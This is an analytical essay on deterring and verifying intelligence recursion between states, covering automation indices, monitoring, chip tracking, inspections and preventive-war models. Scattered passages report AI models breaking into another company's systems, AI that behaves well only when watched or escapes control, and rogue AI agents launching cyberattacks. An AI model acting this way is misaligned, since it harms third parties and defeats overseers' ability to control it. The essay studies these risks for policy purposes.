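By September 2026 much of the work at leading companies fell between AI-assisted research and a recursion. Anthropic published an index that rates its own research and development on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026), Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading corresponds to AL4, at which the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which the AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

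None of it had reached AL5, the level at which an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use without a person (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 2026). Anthropic built the index from its own Slack messages and other internal records, so nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures. The company says it will let independent evaluators check key measurements.

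OpenAI's account is also self-reported. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. This is well short of a recursion, but it is much more help than researchers had when the 2025 paper came out.

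The number of AIs doing research does not determine whether a developer has crossed the red line. Hendrycks's post on X gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs" doing fully automated research as an example of a red line, and the 2025 paper's hypothetical example had 10,000 copies of an AI. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were already doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. But these agents are not world-class researchers working at 100 times human pace, and people still supervise them, so Anthropic has not crossed the line.

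Supervision is a matter of degree too. An automatic monitor checks every action the agents take, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and a person sees about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. This may be a sensible use of reviewers' time, but a rival government could reasonably ask how much human control it represents. The answer matters most to a government that fears an accident. One that fears domination would care more that the share of work led by Claude had risen from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

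Abecassis anticipated the problem, comparing it to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. He wrote that the speed-up AI gives researchers would increase smoothly. A company also has a strong incentive to take the last steps, because human review slows it down. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The final move from AL4 to AL5 might require only a decision to let the AI approve its own work, with no new datacenter or training run. A company could also keep one employee to approve each new model and claim that it had never begun a recursion.

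Companies have trouble judging how close they are to fully automated AI research. Anthropic's tests of how well its models work alone had become too easy to be informative by early 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement without being able to survey the staff.

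METR found that experts also disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for full autonomy or for growth that is faster than exponential. AI companies crossed the line long ago under the first definition, but they have not crossed it under the stricter ones. Two governments could therefore both promise to forbid recursive self-improvement and mean different things by it.

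One response is to draw the line earlier, at a dangerous ability instead of its use. The 2025 paper's appendix lists "critical capabilities" that include autonomous research, sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology. Abecassis doubts that this would help. Developers improve AI broadly, so a model they build to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research, and they can't reliably predict how good it will be. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters, which rivals can observe more easily. Everyone would then have to wait longer for some benefits of advanced AI.

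### Ambiguous threats and recognisable lines

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, but have not said how destructive it would have to be. No rival seems interested in testing that threshold, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that use vague words such as "reasonable", while tax law, which tries to specify everything, is unusually fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a line can be too vague to shape expectations, and give "AGI" as an example. They expect governments to work out the details through continuing talks, and if talks fail, early acts of sabotage would show that a state had gone too far.

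Abecassis sets a stricter test. A red line should be one that a state must cross on the way to the forbidden act, and rivals must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. His example is the American policy of "strategic ambiguity" over Taiwan. Washington does not commit itself to fighting, but Washington and Beijing both know that the line is a large-scale attack on the island, and an invasion would be unmistakable. A successful attack on the power grid would also be hard to miss, even if nobody could immediately say who launched it. With automated research, it would be unclear whether the line had been crossed, since a company that lets Claude lead 40% of its work instead of 26% may regard this as ordinary business.

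The comparison with law has a similar weakness. A word like "reasonable" works in law because judges apply it to one case after another and both sides have to accept the result. The United States and China have no such judge, so each would decide for itself what the other had done. Regular talks could partly fill that role by building up a record of cases that both sides had discussed, but only if the two governments were willing to describe their projects honestly.

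The effect of ambiguity also depends on the size of the threatened loss. Suppose a state gains 1 for each percentage point of its AI research that it automates, and loses 50 if its rival sabotages it. If it knows the rival will do so at 80%, it will stop just below that and gain almost 80, because full automation would leave it with 100 − 50 = 50. If it knows only that the line is somewhere between 30% and 100%, with every point equally likely, it will automate fully, because that still leaves it with 50, while stopping at 30% gives it 30. If it would lose 100 to sabotage under the same uncertainty, full automation would leave it with nothing, so it will stop at 30%.

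In this example, a vague line restrains the builder more than a precise one when the loss is above 70, but does not restrain it at all when the loss is smaller. In the cyber case, crossing the line could bring a nuclear response, so even a small chance of crossing it is frightening. The early steps of MAIM's escalation ladder threaten only delay, which a determined builder might accept. Ambiguity therefore works better at the top of the ladder than at the bottom, where Hendrycks and colleagues want most of the deterrence to happen.

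A vague threat may still suit a state that fears domination, because the state can object to any project that pulls ahead if it hasn't already agreed that some methods are acceptable. A state that fears an accident has more to gain from a definite rule, such as one that no AI may train or deploy its successor until people have tested and approved it. Builders could then avoid sabotage by keeping people in charge, which would give them a reason to accept slower reviews.

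## Whether states can observe and verify each other's AI projects

A rule that people must approve every new AI restrains rival states only if each can check that the other obeys it. Even without such a rule, a state under MAIM has to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one before it decides what to sabotage. It would want to know how much computing power the project has, how capable its AI systems are, and whether the builder can control them. The table shows what a state can learn about each of these from four sources of information.

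| Source | Computing power | Capability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Location and size of large sites | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Chip records | Who bought the chips, and sometimes where they are | A rough guide | Nothing |
| Espionage | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Internal test results | Past accidents, and what staff privately think |
| Inspection | An exact count at declared sites | Tests on the systems themselves | Whether the builder follows its own safety rules |

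### Computing power and capability

Large datacenters are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Hendrycks and colleagues were more confident, writing that satellite imagery can "easily" reveal undeclared datacenters.

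Sales records cover more chips than photographs do. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. It looked only for sites large enough to confirm from public sources, so an intelligence agency could probably do better. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. If 500,000 of these were about as powerful as an H100, their owners could spread them over some 50 sites that satellites might miss. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that there is no public answer to how far a shortage of computing power holds back AI research, so it is unclear whether a recursion could run on chips this scattered.

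Governments could track new chips more easily than old ones. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could therefore track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, and to get harder as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips.

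A determined state could also build datacenters in unusual places, such as the seabed. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), no single method would reveal every underwater datacenter, though governments could watch the ships that lay power cables and the few factories able to make the pressure vessels. A site already in operation would be much harder to find. For now, large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance that running one underwater would be extremely difficult.

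Computing power is also the best clue outsiders have to a model's capability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that went into a model and its benchmark scores. But even with a correlation that high across models of very different sizes, two models of the same size can score very differently, and in a close race those differences decide who is ahead.

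A rival can test the models a company releases, but not those it keeps for its own research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some checks would miss non-public uses of AI, including "unsafe R&D uses", a category that would include a recursion. Espionage can fill part of the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. But a spy who reads the test results learns only what the developer knows, which may be little if the models have become too capable for the tests to measure.

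### Control

Inspectors could confirm that people review an AI's work and that it runs only where the builder claims. Spies could copy reports of past accidents. A history of failures, such as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, is good evidence that a builder's safeguards are weak, but a clean history is much weaker evidence that they are strong, because the AI may not yet be able to escape, or may behave well only while people are watching.

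Other states can't find out whether the builder would keep control of a recursion, because the builder can't safely test the later stages and so doesn't know either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe. It settles for limits on the computing power used in training because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to require one.

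Employees may be the best source of information on control, since they know which safeguards their company skips. Scher proposes anonymous channels for whistleblowers, asylum for them and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. But fully automating AI research, which states most need to detect under MAIM, would leave fewer people with anything to report. Scher adds that AIs doing research are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, though monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections.

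The difficulty of controlling advanced AI is largely the same in every country. If a government worried about an accident finds that its own scientists have no reliable method of control, it can reasonably suspect, without spying, that its rival's scientists have none either. The rival could answer by publishing a method that works, and would lose little by doing so if the method did not also make the AI more capable. But a government worried about domination can't estimate how far ahead a rival is by studying its own laboratories.

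### Arnold's critique

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM requires better observation than the United States and China can achieve. In one of his examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China gets superintelligence first.

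Arnold thinks part of the problem is that the 2025 paper directs attention to the wrong indicators, or too few of them. It stresses computing power, chips and datacenters, which he calls the big three, and mentions a few others, such as the professional activities of AI scientists. He would add a "second big three" of new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, and would also track talent and energy. His main example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies had used for their leading models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

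DeepSeek published R1, so agencies learned of the breakthrough when the model was released. A secret government project would not publish its results. The case still supports Arnold, because agencies that failed to foresee a breakthrough at a commercial firm would probably do worse against a deliberately hidden project.

Later technical work supports Arnold on how ideas begin. Scher cites Peter Barnett's 2025 analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important innovations have different effects at different scales. A project could therefore hide its early discoveries more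 easily than the large experiments it would need to confirm them. Arnold's concern is strongest for a discovery that also removes the need for large experiments.

Arnold also expects progress to come in spurts that espionage and inspection are too slow to catch. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which lasts minutes, hours or days. A frightened government would then have to choose between waiting for clearer information and attacking without it. Even if a recursion takes months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, officials will spend part of that time arguing about what their spies have found.

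Arnold thinks the number of places to watch will strain American and Chinese intelligence services. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, with more in allied countries, and many have several sites. China has the easier task because American laboratories have lax security and operate in an open society. American analysts can study the models that Chinese firms publish, but would find it much harder to infiltrate the firms, which have close ties to the state. The paper suggests that AI-assisted inspection could cope with decentralised development "in the far future", but he objects that observation shouldn't depend on tools that don't exist.

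The number of laboratories may matter less than he suggests, because only those with a very large supply of chips could currently run a fast recursion. A single secret site is a harder problem, since inspectors can only visit places they know about.

Arnold argues that spying can itself cause escalation. A spy who measures a rival's progress sees much the same documents as one who steals its methods, and the rival cannot tell which kind it has caught. To avoid sabotage, each state also has a motive to spread false information that understates its progress. Evidence that a rival is behind would therefore be less reassuring under MAIM than without a threat of attack.

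Arnold calls the proposal a necessary starting point and asks for more indicators and clear thresholds for action. He mentions loss of control among the dangers, but when he explains what could happen if a state fails to detect a project, he describes a rival's dominance. His proposed indicators all help to estimate how fast a rival is advancing, and none measures how well it supervises its AI.

### How often an alarm would be right

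Secret recursions are presumably rare, so even a good warning system's alarms would be unreliable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is running one, and that the system raises an alarm 80% of the time when the rival is and 10% of the time when it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, the 50 with a real recursion would produce 40 alarms, and the other 950 would produce 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, would be correct.

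| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| No change | 30% |
| Detection improves from 80% to 100% | 34% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1% | 81% |
| Prior chance of a recursion is 20% instead of 5% | 67% |
| A second, independent system also raises an alarm | 77% |

Most alarms come from the many cases in which nothing is wrong, so perfect detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are right, while reducing false alarms would raise it a great deal. Arnold's advice to watch more indicators therefore helps only if the government waits for several to agree. If it had two independent systems and reacted to either, 19% of innocent cases would set off an alarm, and the share of alarms that were right would fall to 21%.

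Real indicators are rarely independent. A new cloud service needs more chips, more electricity and more engineers, so all three could falsely suggest a recursion at once. A report from an employee would add more evidence than another photograph of the same building.

Alarms are less reliable for a government that would act only to prevent an accident. If half of all secret recursions escaped control, only 15% of alarms would concern an AI that was going to escape. Still, an alarm raises the chance of a recursion from 5% to 30%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1%. A 30% chance is a good reason to demand an inspection, but a poor reason to launch an attack, which could provoke retaliation even though no recursion was under way.

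### Open Skies and inspection

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will use the threat of sabotage to obtain transparency from each other, so they don't have to rely on spies. Their model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists that treaty among those that states have since abandoned.

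Flights over datacenters would confirm how many large sites a country has, but satellites can mostly do that already. The flights would not distinguish an intelligence recursion from a popular chatbot, because both can run in the same building. Sparing ordinary AI services from sabotage, as the paper proposes, would require inspectors to go inside.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says governments could start physical inspections now. But inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most thorough kind of audit would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, and a group led by Miles Brundage judged it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Scher suggests posting auditors permanently at high-risk companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every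 American nuclear power plant since 1978. Working in a laboratory every day, they would be well placed to notice if staff approved new models without reading the test results.

Inspecting hidden sites requires a different right of access. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has used this right, so no one has seen how a great power would respond.

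### AI inspectors

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that AI systems examine a datacenter's code and commands on site and report only whether the project complies with agreed limits. Unlike a human inspector, who would inevitably remember some secrets, an AI could in principle disclose nothing except its verdict. The paper calls this approach "speculative but increasingly plausible".

By 2026 companies were already using AI to search code for bugs, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of these tools to look for forbidden research. Inspectors would need assurance that every required review takes place, that the AI is competent, that nobody can trick it, and that it is not sabotaging the inspection. A state that doubts whether anyone can control advanced AI therefore has reason to doubt an advanced AI inspector, though a weaker system that both sides had studied for years might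 be good enough.

The verdict is also worthless if the builder shows the inspector one program and runs another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture the traffic between a datacenter's clusters and the outside world, so that inspectors could later check it. The design is schematic and does not address whether the declared work is permissible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes more than 20 mechanisms for this kind of checking, in six layers, but it also lists unsolved research problems. AI inspection is therefore much less mature than human inspection, though it would answer the more important question of what the chips are doing.

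### Chip location checks

A chip can show roughly where it is by replying to a message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 600 km in two milliseconds, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 km away. It could delay its reply to appear farther away, but it could not appear closer than it is. Replies to several servers narrow the area. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify the country but not always the building.

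*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the technique as non-invasive and new to export control, but possible with existing technology or legal frameworks. The technique is meant to detect violations, which governments would still have to investigate and punish. The paper also recommends export control as a way to test methods that later AI agreements could use.

Location checks would help show that a rival had not smuggled chips or moved them out of a declared country. They don't show whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next AI, and they don't help with older chips that nobody has updated. A country that makes its own chips would also have to agree to build location checks into them.

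### Joint off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches in a single phrase, as a form of "multilateral maiming", and give no design. The idea resembles a feature they describe elsewhere, which stops a chip from working unless it regularly receives a cryptographic authorisation. If the chip needed authorisations from two governments, either could halt it by withholding its own. This would be a quicker and less violent alternative to sabotage.

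Kill-switches appear in four of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. They consider a complete shutdown a reliable last resort once all the chips are in monitored buildings, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. That requires access to the building but no new technology. A switch that a foreign government could operate from abroad is much less developed. It would also tempt hackers, since one who obtained a government's key could stop the other country's AI industry.

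Of the four remedies, only the off-switch could stop an AI that had escaped its builder's control, provided the AI had not already copied itself to chips outside the scheme. The off-switch makes up for some of what inspection can't reveal, because a state worried about accidents would not have to predict whether the builder will keep control if the state itself could intervene when control began to fail.

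### Transparency and security

Inspection has often failed for political reasons even where it was technically possible. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors who see enough to check compliance may also learn things that would help their own side in a conflict. States therefore keep arming even when an agreement to stop would save both sides money. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, they argue, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

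In their model, one state can arm in secret and another monitors it. If both value future gains as much as present ones, the first state keeps to an agreement when

[a + d(1 − a)] × S ≥ a × G − C

Here a is the chance that a round of cheating succeeds, and d is the chance that the monitor catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total gain from the agreement, which the monitor can offer as a reward and withdraw if it discovers cheating. G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if the agreement collapses, and C is the cost of cheating. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

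With invented values of S = 10, G = 40 and C = 2, the monitor needs an 11% chance of detecting cheating that succeeds 10% of the time, a 50% chance if it succeeds 20% of the time, and a 73% chance if it succeeds 25% of the time. Each side has to watch the other more closely when a violation could succeed quickly. An agreement against recursion would therefore need very close monitoring, since a recursion could succeed within months.

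This sets a minimum level of openness. Security also sets a maximum, because a monitoring state that learns too much would rather attack than keep to the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in three historical settings, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weakness, and the great powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold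 War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

A limit on the number or size of large datacenters, like a limit on warships, would need few inspectors, at least above the 10-megawatt threshold. A ban on recursion is closer to a ban on turning nuclear material into bombs, which Coe and Vaynman give as a hard case because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise. Inspectors checking for recursion would have to examine research companies' software and records, which contain the companies' most valuable secrets.

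The danger of inspection is especially direct when each side is preparing to sabotage the other. An inspector who checks the cooling system and the network learns how to disable them, and one who finds out where a developer keeps copies of its models learns how to prevent the project from recovering. Inspecting an AI's safeguards would show a saboteur how to switch them off. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller makes the general point that transparency may reduce a rival's suspicion while increasing its ability to attack.

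Under MAIM, AI projects are meant to remain vulnerable to sabotage, so a government that accepted the theory would object less to inspections that exposed weak points. Espionage also weakens the objection to inspections, because a rival that can already read a laboratory's messages has fewer secrets left to discover. But inspectors could learn how to build the AI, which the theory does not require a state to reveal. As laboratories improve their defences against spies, they will have more to lose from admitting inspectors.

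In a chapter of the same RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear inspectors visit specialised facilities that reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces. But they argue that civilian and military AI are so alike and so widespread that nobody could verify limits on them without exposing sensitive secrets. They consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency "fundamentally flawed".

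Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion applies best to military AI in general, whereas MAIM targets only the few projects with enough chips for a recursion. They weaken their case by claiming that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised manufacturing, since the small number of firms that can make advanced chips suggests otherwise. They point out that DeepSeek built competitive models despite American export controls, but that is better evidence that the controls have gaps than that governments cannot trace large numbers of chips. Their argument is stronger for the work inside the datacenter. Unless AI inspectors or something like them become reliable, a state will have to reveal a good deal to prove that it is not running a recursion.

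### Whether deterrence makes inspection more likely

Hendrycks and Khoja accept Arnold's point that poor observation and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of conflict. They argue that states in any race to superintelligence would have the same trouble observing each other, so this doesn't count against MAIM in particular, and that MAIM at least includes a recommendation for inspections to reduce the danger.

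This argument is persuasive as a comparison with an unrestrained race, but it doesn't make the observations better, and preparing sabotage gives states more ways to act on a false alarm. The case for MAIM therefore depends on whether the inspections would happen.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states "are not going to rush to implement verification mechanisms without a strong cause", and that the threat of sabotage supplies one. Coe and Vaynman's model gives this some support. In the earlier example, cheating succeeds 25% of the time and the monitor needs a 73% chance of catching it. Suppose sabotage would lower the builder's payoff by 6 if the agreement collapsed. The total gain from agreement would rise from 10 to 16, and the advantage of successful cheating over collapse would rise from 40 to 46. The monitor would then need only a 46% chance of detection, so a less intrusive inspection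 would be enough.

The threat also makes inspection more dangerous to accept, because a state that is ready to sabotage a datacenter can use what its inspectors learn to do it. Whether the threat helps depends on which effect is larger. It is most likely to help with checks that reveal little a saboteur could use, such as chip location and the number of large sites, and least likely to help with detailed access to models and safeguards. The first kind of check mostly helps a state estimate how powerful its rival might become, but the state needs detailed access to judge how carefully the rival is supervising its AI.

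Rivals have also accepted inspectors for reasons other than fear of attack. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as new leadership or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Such uncertainty has led states to risk agreements with intensive verification where they had expected each other to cheat.

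## Whether the threat of sabotage prevents war or provokes it

When inspectors cannot determine how close a rival is to superintelligence, a government has to decide how to respond to a power it may soon face. Political scientists call this the problem of preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later.

### The preventive-war problem

James Fearon explained the problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger can demand better terms later, and no court can hold it to the terms it accepts today. Its rival may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning, even though both states would be better off with a binding promise.

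Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each of them over the whole future. Today each would win a war half the time, and a war would do each of them damage worth 10, so fighting is worth 40 to each and an even split is better for both. Now suppose one state is about to overtake the other. Only 20 of the 100 can be enjoyed before the shift, and afterwards the declining state would win a war one time in ten. Fighting for the remaining 80 would then gain it 8 on average and do it damage worth 10, so the rising state could leave it nothing. Even if the rising state concedes everything before the shift, the declining state gets only 20 from peace, so it does better by attacking now. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 40%, it could expect 22 after the shift, 42 in all, and it would keep the peace.

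A superintelligence would make the problem worse because the shift in power could be far larger than any that economic growth produces, and it could arrive within months, leaving little time for concessions. Also, if a state could disable its rival's nuclear weapons, nobody could hold it to its promises. But a government can halt an AI project, whereas it can hardly halt the growth of its population or economy. The two states can therefore bargain over the project itself, provided each can check what the other is doing.

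Sabotage gives the weaker state another option. Suppose it costs 5 and works half the time, and that the even split survives when it works. Sabotage is then worth 30 on average to the weaker state, as long as the other side does not retaliate. The table shows what the weaker state would do at different costs of war.

| Cost of war | Value of giving in | Value of fighting now | Value of sabotage | Choice without sabotage | Choice with sabotage |
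|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 | War | War |
| 25 | 20 | 25 | 30 | War | Sabotage |
| 60 | 20 | −10 | 30 | Giving in | Sabotage |

In the middle row, sabotage replaces a war. In the last row, it replaces giving in, so it creates a risk of war. The weaker state would accept up to a 25% chance that its sabotage starts a war it would not have started on purpose.

Whether two nuclear powers belong in the last row depends on how bad giving in would be, as well as on how destructive a war between them would be. If the weaker state expected to be subjugated and valued giving in at −30, it would fight even at a cost of 60. Sabotage would then be worth 5 and would again replace a war. Whether MAIM prevents war therefore depends largely on whether governments think domination by a rival with superintelligence would be worse than a nuclear war.

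### Fearon's view of advanced AI

Fearon himself doubts that AI will produce so large a shift. In a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, and he does not expect it to produce a perfect defence. Nobody could test such a complicated strike under real conditions, and the target could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He is more worried that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and subvert societies.

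If he is right, a state that falls behind has less to fear, and nuclear powers belong in the last row of the table. They would then risk war unnecessarily by resorting to sabotage.

But governments may disagree with him. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

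Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether slowing AI would help. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Sabotage slows a project without revealing how far it has got. Repeated maiming attacks would therefore lengthen the most dangerous period if Kreps is right, but they might give developers useful time if Brundage is. A government that feared an accident would be more likely to agree with Brundage.

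### Attacks on poor information

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND also objected that threats to sabotage AI development are "unilateral and coercive", a phrase Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. The RAND researchers warned that a state with poor intelligence about its rival's progress might attack too early.

The temptation to attack early is strong because a later attack is less likely to succeed. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has begun an intelligence recursion, and that an attack today would stop a real one 80% of the time. If it spied for two more months, it would attack only if it was 90% sure, but by then an attack would succeed only 40% of the time. If the spies confirm every real recursion, attacking now and waiting compare as follows.

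| Policy | Chance of stopping a real recursion | Chance of attacking an innocent project |
|---|---|---|
| Attack today | 24% | 70% |
| Wait two months | 12% | 3% |

Attacking today doubles the chance of stopping a recursion but leads to many more mistaken attacks. On these figures, a government will attack today if it thinks missing a recursion is at least five to six times as bad as attacking an innocent project. A government that expects domination or extinction could easily think so. It will not wait two months for better intelligence, because the opportunity will have shrunk by then.

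A government that expects sabotage could also easily blame its rival for an attack by escaped AI agents that nobody controlled. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes exercises in which participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack, because that would shape the international response. OpenAI's models have already broken into another company's systems. If the victim had been a state laboratory in a hostile country, its government might have thought the attack was deliberate. Loss of control can therefore lead to war between states even if the escaped AI itself does little damage.

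Even if the threat of sabotage deters when attacks can't be attributed, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, the victim of an actual attack has to decide whether to retaliate and against whom. A wrong guess could draw an uninvolved country into the conflict.

### More than two states

Most accounts of MAIM concern the United States and China, but any state with capable hackers or missiles could attack an AI project. Suppose five states are watching a project, and each has an independent 5% chance of attacking it in a given year. The chance that at least one attacks that year is about 23%, and with ten such states it is about 40%.

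The states are unlikely to be equally alarmed, so peace depends mainly on the most frightened one, just as safety in a race depends mainly on the most reckless builder. If one state has a 20% chance of attacking and the other four have a 2% chance each, the chance that at least one attacks is about 26%. Completely reassuring those four would lower it only to 20%.

The attacking state may well have a weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country such as Russia might prefer "outright preventive war" if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Such a state cannot catch up by racing, and it has little AI to lose if its victim sabotages it in return, so the "mutual" part of MAIM hardly applies to it. To deter it, the victim would have to threaten something else, such as the attacker's power grid or armed forces, which would bring both sides closer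 to open war.

An agreement between the United States and China would not remove this danger. Russia could see a joint superintelligence that satisfied both countries as domination by two rivals instead of one. Promises to share the benefits might help, but Fearon's problem would arise again, because Russia would have to trust the partners after they no longer needed its consent. If Russia mainly feared an accident, it could want something easier to give, such as a place for its scientists on the inspection team.

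### War games

No state has openly attacked a rival's frontier AI project to slow it down, so researchers have used games to explore when one might. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game centered on preventive action between the United States and China. RAND designed it to study when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. An attacker could aim to secure its own lead or to keep the other side from reaching AGI first. RAND offers only "initial observations and hypotheses" from the early plays, which is appropriate because researchers can use the game to explore what might lead a government to attack, but not to estimate how likely an attack is.

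*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an earlier RAND exercise in which participants advised the US government on what to do after the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought there was to act, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. This supports Mueller's point about beliefs. It also suggests that the officials most convinced of the danger of domination would allow the least time to check whether they were right.

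RAND has also run a broader game about relations between states as AGI spreads, described in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025). The tabletop exercises that Abecassis reported, in which players sabotaged each other but kept racing, are closer to MAIM.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), published on the national security website War on the Rocks, explains why such results are hard to interpret. League and Dawson note that war games usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, including the players' backgrounds and their state of mind on the day. Games also give players "a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality". Someone who has set aside an afternoon for a simulated crisis will want something to happen, whereas a president can often choose to do nothing.

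The small number of runs is a problem even without this bias. If players attacked in three games out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. League and Dawson's own war game had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. Computers can repeat a game thousands of times, which would narrow that range, but the results would show how AI models play, not how governments behave. Games are more useful for finding possibilities that planners have overlooked, such as an official who skips the normal procedure because time seems short.

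### Two models of the rivalry

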